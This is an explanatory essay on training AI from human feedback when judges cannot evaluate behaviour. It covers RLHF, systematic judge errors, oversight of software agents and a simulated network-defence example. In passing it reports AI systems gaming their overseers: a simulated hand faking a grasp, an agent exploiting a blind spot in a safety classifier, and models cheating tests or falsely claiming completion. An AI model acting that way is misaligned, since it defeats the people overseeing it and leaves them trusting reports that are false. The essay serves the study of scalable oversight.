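# Human feedback on behaviour that humans cannot evaluate

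## How machines learn from human demonstrations and judgements

Engineers often train AI systems using human demonstrations of a task or human judgements of the system's behaviour. This approach is useful when nobody can write down a formula for success, which is the case for most of what people want from a chatbot or a household robot. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving wrote that one way to align an AI system with human preferences is to ask people during training which behaviours are safe and useful. This requires people to recognise good or bad behaviour, which they sometimes cannot do because the behaviour is too complex to understand or the task is hard to judge or demonstrate. The post gives two examples, "an agent that acts in a computer security-related environment" and "an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots", and attributes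 the difficulty in both to "very large, non-visual observation spaces". Amodei and Irving proposed a debate between two AI systems before a human judge as a remedy, but the difficulty applies to any method that takes its goal from people.

### States, policies and returns

The *state* of an environment is everything true of it at a given moment. For a robot washing dishes in a kitchen, the state includes where each plate is, how hot the water is, and whether grease is still on the underside of a bowl. An *observation* is the part of the state that someone sees, such as the image from the robot's camera or the view of a person in the doorway. The *observation space* is the set of all observations the environment can produce. In the kitchen these are pictures, which people read easily, but in other environments they may be columns of numbers.

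The robot chooses its next action from what it observes, using a rule called a *policy*. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run at the sink, from the first dirty plate to the last.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the robot improves by trial and error against a *reward*, a number that a programmed function R assigns to each state. The total over a trajectory is the *return*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define it as

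G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s is the whole trajectory, s₀, s₁ and so on are its successive states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, a clean plate arriving in the rack earns 1, and a broken plate costs 2. A run with five clean plates and one broken one then has a return of 3. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

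The hard part is writing the reward function, R. In a real kitchen, R would have to cover chipped rims, wasted water and knives left point up, and the robot would have to compute it from its own sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg: an engineer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often earn it without doing what anybody wanted.

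### Learning from demonstrations

The most direct way around the problem is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. A person washes the dishes, perhaps by steering the robot's arm, and the recording provides a long list of situations, each paired with the action the person took. The network then learns to predict the action from the situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. This method uses no reward function. If the person always starts with the glasses, the robot will too, whether or not the order matters.

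Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the person's actions were good choices, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. If someone washes glasses first and changes the water halfway through, the algorithm might infer that glasses need clean water. A robot with two basins could then achieve the same goal in an order nobody had shown it.

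Both methods need a person who can produce the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which a person would struggle to control well. Their method only requires the person to recognise good performance, which they may still be able to do.

### Learning from comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, before the method had its current name. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

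The robot at the sink starts by making some clumsy attempts. A *judge*, meaning the person (or stand-in for a person) whose approval trains the system, watches two of them and picks the better one. After many such choices, the algorithm fits a *reward model*, a second neural network that scores each moment of an attempt, so that the attempts the judge preferred get higher totals. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score highly on the reward model, which can rate millions of moments that the judge will never watch. The robot makes new attempts, the judge compares some of them, and the cycle repeats.

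To get from picks to numbers, the algorithm needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one, in the notation of Lang and colleagues, is

P(s preferred to s′) = sigmoid(β × (G(s) − G(s′))), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here s and s′ are the two trajectories, and β measures how closely the judge's choices follow the difference in return. Suppose the robot cleans four plates and breaks none in run s, for a return of 4, and s′ is the run above, with a return of 3. The judge then prefers s with probability sigmoid(β), which is about 73 per cent when β = 1, 95 per cent when β = 3, and 52 per cent, close to chance, when β = 0.1. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

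To fit the reward model, the algorithm applies the formula in reverse, using the judge's picks to find the returns. Suppose the model rates s at 4 and s′ at 3, which gives s a 73 per cent chance of being picked. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge picks s, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if she picks s′. In the second case, the correction moves the two ratings closer together. The algorithm repeats this over all the comparisons until the total penalty stops falling.

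A theorem supports the hope that this recovers what the judge wants. Each probability in the formula corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so a judge who picks s 73 per cent of the time (at β = 1) has revealed a difference of 1. Lang and colleagues restate a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues that if the judge sees everything and chooses by the formula, unlimited comparisons determine all the returns up to a constant added to every one of them. This constant does not affect which policy is best, so comparisons alone are enough to identify the best policy.

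The theorem still holds if the judge makes random mistakes, because they average out, but it does not cover a *systematic error*, a mistake that always goes the same way. If the judge mistakes shiny plates for clean ones, her choices fit a return that depends on shine, and collecting more of them reinforces that error in the reward model.

### The experiments of 2017

In a 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to modern neural networks. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had its own reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the result. In the games, they also blacked out the on-screen score.

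Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left, the right, a tie or "can't tell", typically within three to five seconds. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they had seen. For a simulated robot called Hopper, better meant that its centre moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Judges of the Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes. The algorithm counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded every "can't tell". It also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

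On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell well short on others. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the judges saw less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share at about 0.1 per cent.

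Human judgements sometimes trained an agent better than the built-in reward did. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by trial and error, so the score gives it little to learn from. Human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one that learned from the score with a comparable algorithm.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In that time, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800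 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them.

These results showed that a modest number of quick judgements can train a complex behaviour. They are weaker evidence about human judges, because the researchers did the judging themselves for the backflip and the other new behaviours, and each curve for human feedback comes from a single training run. Nearly everything that counted in the tasks was also visible on the screen. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques at the joints, but the researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

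The method did worse when behaviour was harder to judge. In Qbert, a game about hopping across a pyramid of blocks, agents with human judges never got past the first level, while agents whose comparisons came from a program with access to the true score eventually learned the game. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing to watch. In another task, a simulated hand learned to make it look to the judges as if it were grasping an object. The method also had trouble when the judges stopped early in training. A Pong agent sometimes learned to keep the ball going back and forth endlessly, because the reward model was by then rating situations that nobody had judged.

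### How developers combine the signals today

For a language model, the trajectory is an answer or a conversation, and human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, February 2026 edition) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into three kinds. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. Lambert notes that models trained heavily with verifiable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF.

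Other AI models now also do much of the comparing that people used to do, working from written principles or scoring rubrics. They are cheaper and faster, but Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that such data became good enough only once models of GPT-4's class existed. Manning, the textbook's publisher, describes human judgements in its summary as noisy with little bias and AI judgements as consistent but more biased, and says that in practice developers use AI for most judgements and people for hard or sensitive cases. The leading companies still use people. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", and OpenAI lists material from human trainers among the training data of GPT-5.5.

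Automatic checks can replace human judges only on tasks for which someone can write a check. A pipeline that sends its hard cases to people relies on human judgement where that judgement is most likely to fail.

### What the methods assume about people

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning assume a demonstrator who can do the task well enough to be worth learning from. Comparisons assume less of the person. Casper and colleagues say the advantage of RLHF is that identifying good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. For example, few people could steer Hopper through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed on its foot.

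The judge still has to tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's 2017 post says that the algorithm is only as good as the judge's intuition about which behaviours look correct, and that a judge with a poor grasp of the task may give less helpful feedback. People could judge the backflip by watching it, but they may have no intuition about what correct behaviour looks like in the traffic of a computer network or the combined movements of several hundred industrial robots.

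## What a person needs in order to judge an action

On tasks that are harder to judge than a backflip, a judge's approval is a poorer guide to what the system should do. The argument that this produces bad behaviour has four premises:

1. Training moves a system towards behaviour that the judge approves.
2. In some environments, the judge's approval departs from what is good.
3. The departures are systematic rather than random.
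4. Training favours behaviour that judges wrongly approve, so such behaviour becomes more common.

The 2017 experiments are good evidence for premise 1, since the agents came to do what the judges picked. To test premise 2, researchers need to compare approval with a more reliable measure of quality, such as a hidden game score or an expert's verdict. To test premise 3, they need several people to judge the same behaviour, so that they can see whether people make mistakes on the same items. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because researchers have to measure approval and true quality throughout training and find that approval rises while quality stalls or falls. A study of people misjudging a fixed set of answers would not establish whether this happens.

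*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports from an AI system contain a flaw, and reviewers notice ten of these flaws. If training eliminates those ten, the error rate halves, but reviewers catch none of the errors that remain. If a missed flaw also makes a report more impressive than an honest one, the reports get worse, because training then rewards the system for producing more such flaws.

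The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. It cites figures from developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models take shortcuts, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

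### Errors that more judges cannot remove

If judges made independent mistakes, a developer could fix the problem by hiring more of them. Take eleven judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time and who err independently. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11, which is about 0.988

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. The panel is right 98.8 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

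Now suppose that the judges are wrong 20 per cent of the time because one plate in five is shiny but dirty, and shine fools them all. The panel is then right 80 per cent of the time, however many judges it has. Pooling can even reduce accuracy, because a large panel magnifies its average member's tendency to be right or wrong. If each judge independently has a 40 per cent chance of seeing through a misleading answer, the majority on a panel of eleven is right only about 25 per cent of the time, and on a panel of 101 about 2 per cent.

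Experts can share an error too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists polled in 1880 would have endorsed it, and a system trained on their approval would have learned to endorse it too. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

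### Five obstacles

A judge can go wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

A person judging an action may not see the relevant facts. If she checks washed dishes through a camera that never shows the underside of a bowl, she will approve one that is greasy underneath. Studying the same picture for another hour would not help, so she needs a second camera or a sensor.

A reviewer may have too much to read. A software agent might change 400 files overnight, each readable on its own but together too many for one person to read by morning. More reviewers would help, as would a summary that the reviewer has reason to trust.

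A person may lack the expertise to judge an action. For example, a radiologist can spot a bleed on a brain scan that most people would miss. The remedy is to train the person or find someone who has the expertise.

A person judging an action may be unable to foresee its consequences. A new timing for one set of traffic lights can look sensible and still cause jams across town a month later, once drivers have changed their routes. A simulation or a trial could reveal this, and so could waiting for the result, if a bad result is tolerable.

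Finally, she may have too little time. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people checked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit the judges to 45 seconds.

Giving a judge more time prevents errors caused by haste. It may also help when there is too much to read, if she can read faster than the system writes. It makes up for a lack of expertise only if she spends it studying, and it lets her see an action's consequences only if they occur before she has to decide. It never gives her facts she has no access to. A developer could therefore narrow down the causes of errors by giving judges more time and seeing which errors persist. Amodei and Irving attributed the difficulty of their network and robot examples to very large, non-visual observation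 spaces. They could have meant missing facts, too much material or a lack of expertise, and the remedy depends on which.

Good judgement also achieves little if the person cannot act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

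### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks by how well people can judge the results. A *crisp* task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, for example about what a research paper implies. A task is *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

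Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could define a bus in terms of pixels. People agree on the answer without being able to state the rule, so a task can have one of the two marks of a crisp task without the other.

Disagreement alone does not make a task hard to supervise. Critics on a poetry jury may disagree because they value different things, without any of them mistaking a bad poem for a good one. A system trained on their votes would learn an average of their tastes, which may be dull.

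A long mathematical proof is harder to classify. Whether it holds is a crisp question, but a tired referee can miss a false step on page 90, and Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models. If someone translates the proof into a formal language, a program can check every step. Without that translation, human judges can still get a crisp question wrong.

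Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy ones. Tests can show whether the code for an experiment runs correctly, but not whether the experiment measures what the researcher cares about. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. This work involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results, even though it looks crisp.

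The classification also depends on the judge. Reading a brain scan is hard for most people to supervise but much easier for a radiologist. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for experiments, because researchers can use the expert's answer to check whether a method has helped the non-expert. They doubt that anyone's unaided judgement is good enough for the tasks that worry them most, such as estimating whether a new AI system is safe from a large body of related evidence.

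### "Trial without Error"

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment, measured how much human time it takes to have a person judge every action. The goal was for an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this, because the agent learns that an action is terrible only by trying it or something like it.

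In one scheme, the agent proposes an action and a person either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. The agent receives a penalty whenever its action is replaced. A classifier called the Blocker is then trained on the recorded decisions to imitate the person, and it permanently takes over the supervision.

The researchers tried this on three Atari games, and two of them watched the first four and a half hours of training. They chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game, which was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by a person and then by the Blocker learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any.

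A comparison agent received the penalty, but nobody blocked its actions, and it never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

In Road Runner the scheme cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. The game gives the agent an incentive to die at the right moment, because it then repeats the first level, where it scores more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers spent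 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

This failure resembles premise 4, with the Blocker in the role of the judge. Through random exploration, the agent found behaviour that the Blocker misjudged, and reward then reinforced that behaviour. But the reward came from the game's score, so the failure does not show what happens when approval itself is the reward.

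Saunders and colleagues also estimated how the human labour would grow. The time a person must spend is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Had it behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

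The conditions made the actions easy to judge. Everything relevant was on the screen, the researchers slowed the games down, and they chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the person needed no skill at the game. Missing facts, lack of expertise and distant consequences were therefore not obstacles. The amount of judging required was still enough on its own to make the method impractical for harder games.

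Later work has reduced the labour involved. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the Atari experiment as part of a wider line of research in which people override an agent as it learns. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a robot arm with a second learned controller that decides when the arm needs help. Automatic routines then provide the help, either by steering the arm back towards a recorded demonstration or by running programmed movements. People kept an emergency override. Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the arm succeeded 89.67 per cent of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.77 per cent. A system that relied on a human operator succeeded 83.67 per cent of the time with a rate of 54.03 per cent. Anyone can see whether the robot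 has succeeded at these tasks, so the result concerns how much human supervision is needed and does not address what to do when people cannot tell.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Flawed approval would be much less of a worry if people could check a system's work far more easily than they could do it themselves. Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments, has argued for years that checking is easier. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including research on aligning AI with human intentions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the narrower claim that it holds for many of the tasks people care about.

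In his 2024 talk, Leike said that a developer who hires people to demonstrate alignment research can train a system up to some level of skill. If those people can recognise good research that they could not have produced, he explained, their judgements can take the system beyond that level. AI assistants could then make the judging easier, which would allow people to improve the system further.

Some examples clearly support Leike's view that checking is easier than doing. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is correct. During his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce. Leike himself gave counterexamples. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is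 easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He said that what matters is whether checking is easier for the tasks people are interested in, and claimed that it is for academic research.

Factors of a number and digital signatures are easy to check because a short calculation shows whether they are correct. There is no such check for a claim that a program has no security holes. Finding one hole would disprove the claim, but a reviewer who finds none may have missed one, and someone can plant a hole in far less time than a reviewer needs to search the whole program.

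The principle that judging is easier than producing also doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right, which training requires. A proof may be easier to check than to invent but still too hard for the person asked to check it. Checking may also depend on tools. Leike reported that people were "not that great" at finding faulty code in an OpenAI experiment that did not let them run the code or write tests.

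Another reply is that the standards people check against may be incomplete. A judge compares a proposal with the criteria she knows, such as cost, speed and legality. Noticing that an important criterion is missing may take a better understanding of the problem than satisfying the known ones.

Leike's side answers that people do recognise good work by colleagues, and that research could hardly progress if they did not. The analogy is weaker for a system trained on approval. A colleague usually tries to solve the problem, and the work persuades others partly because it succeeds. Training on approval selects directly for what persuades, so someone who judges her colleagues' papers reliably may be less reliable on the system's.

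Neither side can settle the question for all tasks at once. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Leike's principle is most convincing when a check is short and decisive, or when a reviewer can safely run the output and observe the result. It is less convincing when the judge must weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence.

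### How developers review software agents

Software should be relatively easy to check, since reviewers can run the code and many are experts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise software agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the output afterwards. In review, they relied on four shortcuts: they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a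 month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

Developers reviewed agents' code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. Several found an agent's code harder to review than their own, and they had to review it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else.

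One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. The panel of eleven judges is based on the same reasoning, which assumes that mistakes are independent. If the agents learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much output too quickly for anyone to follow completely. Interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let errors through. The participants were also experienced developers who mostly gave agents small tasks, so the study may understate the difficulty for other people and longer tasks.

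Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI-produced work to overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read good code closely and say nothing.

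One proposal is to test the reviewers. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. Between them, they would need a thorough understanding of its design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with its main findings. They would not have to explain the internal workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands. If the team failed, it would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had corrected the failure. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

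Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people review more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them. An audit could expose a team that had approved code it never read or lacked the expertise to follow. It would help less if nobody had recorded a relevant fact, or if the auditor shared a mistaken assumption with the team.

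## Two examples: defending a computer network and coordinating industrial robots

The two examples that OpenAI published in 2018 are only a phrase each, one about computer security and one about a large set of industrial robots, and the judge's task in each would depend on the details. Researchers in network defence already share a test environment, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), an open-source simulator in which one program attacks a computer network and another defends it. The Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence-research partnership, used CybORG for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges, which *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes.

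### A network of 13 machines

The second competition, CAGE 2, is one of the most popular environments for training a single defensive agent. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes its network as 13 machines in three subnets, which are sections separated by firewalls. One subnet has five machines belonging to ordinary users, the enterprise subnet has three machines plus the defender's own, and the operational subnet has four, including the server that the attacker wants to disrupt.

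At each step the defending agent observes four bits for each machine, 52 in total, which describe the machine's state and any sign of the attacker. It then chooses one of 145 actions, which are variations on six basic ones: do nothing, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy, or set up a decoy. A run in the competition lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the attacker starts each run with full control of one user's machine. One of the three scripted attackers, B-line, knows enough about the network to take the shortest route to the operational server.

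A CAGE 2 observation has 52 bits, which gives 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, possible values. A greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has 2⁵⁶⁴⁴⁸, and people judge pictures at a glance, so the size of the observation space cannot explain why CAGE 2 is hard to judge. Its non-visual format matters more. A person who does not know what each bit stands for cannot interpret a row of 52 ones and zeros. Even after someone translates the bits into "suspicious activity on server 2", the reader has to know what an intruder could do from server 2.

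Real networks are much larger. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulator to test whether its methods scale. The smallest network has 16 machines, 178 actions and runs of 200 steps. The largest, which is still only the size of a small office's network, has 61 machines, 673 actions and runs of 500 steps.

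### Two runs for a judge to compare

CAGE 2 has a built-in reward, which makes it possible to work out which of two runs is better. In each step the defender receives

r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

where H is the number of user machines in the attacker's hands, S is the number of servers in the attacker's hands, B is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts a machine's service. Restoring a machine carries a penalty because it interrupts the service for one step. The best possible reward is 0.

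In the first of two imaginary 30-step runs, run A, the attacker seizes a second user machine at step 3, and the defender restores it at step 7. The defender also restores two servers by step 10 because of unusual traffic. Nothing else happens. The attacker controls the second machine for four steps, which gives a penalty of 0.4, and the three restorations add a penalty of 3, so the return is −3.4 (with γ, the discount on later rewards, set to 1).

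In run B, the attacker seizes the same user machine at step 3 and keeps it, while the defender continues monitoring and interrupts nobody. The attacker takes an enterprise server at step 16 and the operational server at step 24, and disrupts the operational server in each of the last five steps. The penalties are 2.8 for the user machine, 15 for the enterprise server, 7 for the operational server and 50 for the disruption, so the return is −74.8.

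A judge who watches only the first ten steps will probably choose run B, because by then run A has accumulated a penalty of 3.4 and run B only 0.8. Under the usual formula for comparisons, with β = 1, she prefers B with probability sigmoid(2.6), or about 93 per cent. Seeing the true condition of every machine would not change this, because the harm has not happened yet.

Seeing the whole run would correct that mistake, but other facts could still be missing. For example, the defender's observations may never show the intrusion at step 16. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in CAGE 2 that hid intrusions this way by making detection much less likely on certain machines. In the fourth competition, CAGE 4, the defender may learn only that the success of its last action is "unknown", according to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025). CAGE 4 also has several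 defending agents, and each can observe only its own subnet (*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2024).

Bates and colleagues found another gap, which comes from dividing time into steps. The attacker and the defender both act within a step, and the observation arrives at the end. If the attacker seizes a machine and the defender cleans it before the step ends, neither the observation nor the reward reflects the intrusion, though in a real network the intruder could have copied a file in that time. In one illustration, the attacker holds three machines during the step and two at the end. Bates and colleagues score each step by the larger of these two numbers.

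The judge cannot tell whether the two precautionary restorations in run A were useful. The attacker may have been about to take those servers, or the traffic may have been harmless and the defender interrupted people's work for nothing. The network is quiet afterwards in either case. To find out, she would have to rerun the simulation without the restorations, and nobody can rerun a real intrusion.

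An attacker also has a reason to look harmless. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) describes a scripted attacker called Meander that tries to establish a quiet, long-term presence on every machine. The simulator can also include ordinary users, whose activity appears alongside the attacker's. The scripted attackers do not study the judge, but a human intruder can learn which events worry analysts and avoid causing them, so some of what a judge misses has been deliberately hidden from her.

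Finally, people can disagree about which run is better even when they know everything. A hospital may prefer to keep an infected machine running until the end of an operation, while an archive of secret documents would shut it down at once. Mujtaba and colleagues handle this by letting an operator adjust a trained agent without retraining it. The adjusted policy is

π(a) = (1 − α) × π₁(a) + α × π₂(a)

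where π₁(a) is the probability that the original policy gives to action a, π₂(a) is the probability under a second policy that favours the operator's priorities, and α is between 0 and 1. If the original policy restores a server with probability 0.8, the second does so with probability 0.2, and α is 0.3, the result is 0.62. In the simulator, an adaptive version that varied α during an attack improved protection of the chosen priorities while preserving most of the defence. The second policy depends on a model that predicts how each action affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The operator no longer has to judge each action, but she does have to trust those predictions.

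### The volume of alerts

A log is a list of events such as logins and file transfers. Reading a million log lines at one a second takes 11.6 days without a break, or about 35 eight-hour working days. Few people would read as attentively on the last day as on the first.

Security teams therefore rely on software that raises alerts about suspicious events. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) uses 74,909 such alerts from a 90-day period, each with an analyst's verdict on whether it was a real threat. That is about 830 alerts a day, which would take nearly 14 hours to review at one minute each.

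Ghifiardi and Rachman described each alert by seven features, such as its category, its direction and the time of day, and found only 503 distinct combinations. An analyst could review one example of each in a day or two, but she would then have to assume that alerts with the same seven features should get the same verdict. That assumption can fail, because an attacker's login and an employee's can share all seven.

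One system that Ghifiardi and Rachman tested, trained by reinforcement learning, selected groups of similar alerts to pass on to analysts. It could pass on about 11,000 alerts with practically no false alarms, but the period contained 37,205 real threats, so at that setting it left out at least 26,000 of them. An analyst who reviewed only what the system passed on would see an almost perfect record. Even that record depends on how alerts are counted, because when they were ranked individually, about half of the system's top 10,487 were harmless. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider this ranking distorted by ties between alerts with identical features.

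The analysts' verdicts may not be independent of the software either. The alert's category alone distinguished the threat from the harmless alert in about 99.5 per cent of pairs. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that the categories may reflect earlier analysts' decisions. If so, the analysts and the software could make the same mistakes, and an agent trained on the verdicts would learn them.

### People who worked with defensive agents

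Some researchers already train alert systems on analysts' preferences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes how analysts compare ways of ranking alerts, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy using the reward model. The most complete system in the survey, L2DHF, also learns when to leave an alert to a person. The survey lists as open problems that analysts are inconsistent with one another and that policies can score well on a measure that does not reflect how many attacks they detect.

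Du and colleagues had 120 people do the task themselves, defending a small network adapted from the CAGE scenario for seven episodes of 25 steps. At each step, participants saw a table with each machine's name, address, subnet, last detected activity and level of compromise. They chose a machine and one of four actions, then saw how many points they had lost. They did worse against an attacker that went straight for its target than against one that wandered, but they improved more against the direct attacker. They had help that a judge of a real network lacks, since they saw their losses immediately after each step and had no ordinary users to confuse them.

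Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, used an attacker that learned as it played. Eighty software and IT workers each protected one of six machines per round for 40 rounds. Half also saw forecasts of how the attack was likely to move. Aref and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit from the forecasts. The study could detect only fairly large effects, and participants picked which version to play, so a smaller benefit is possible.

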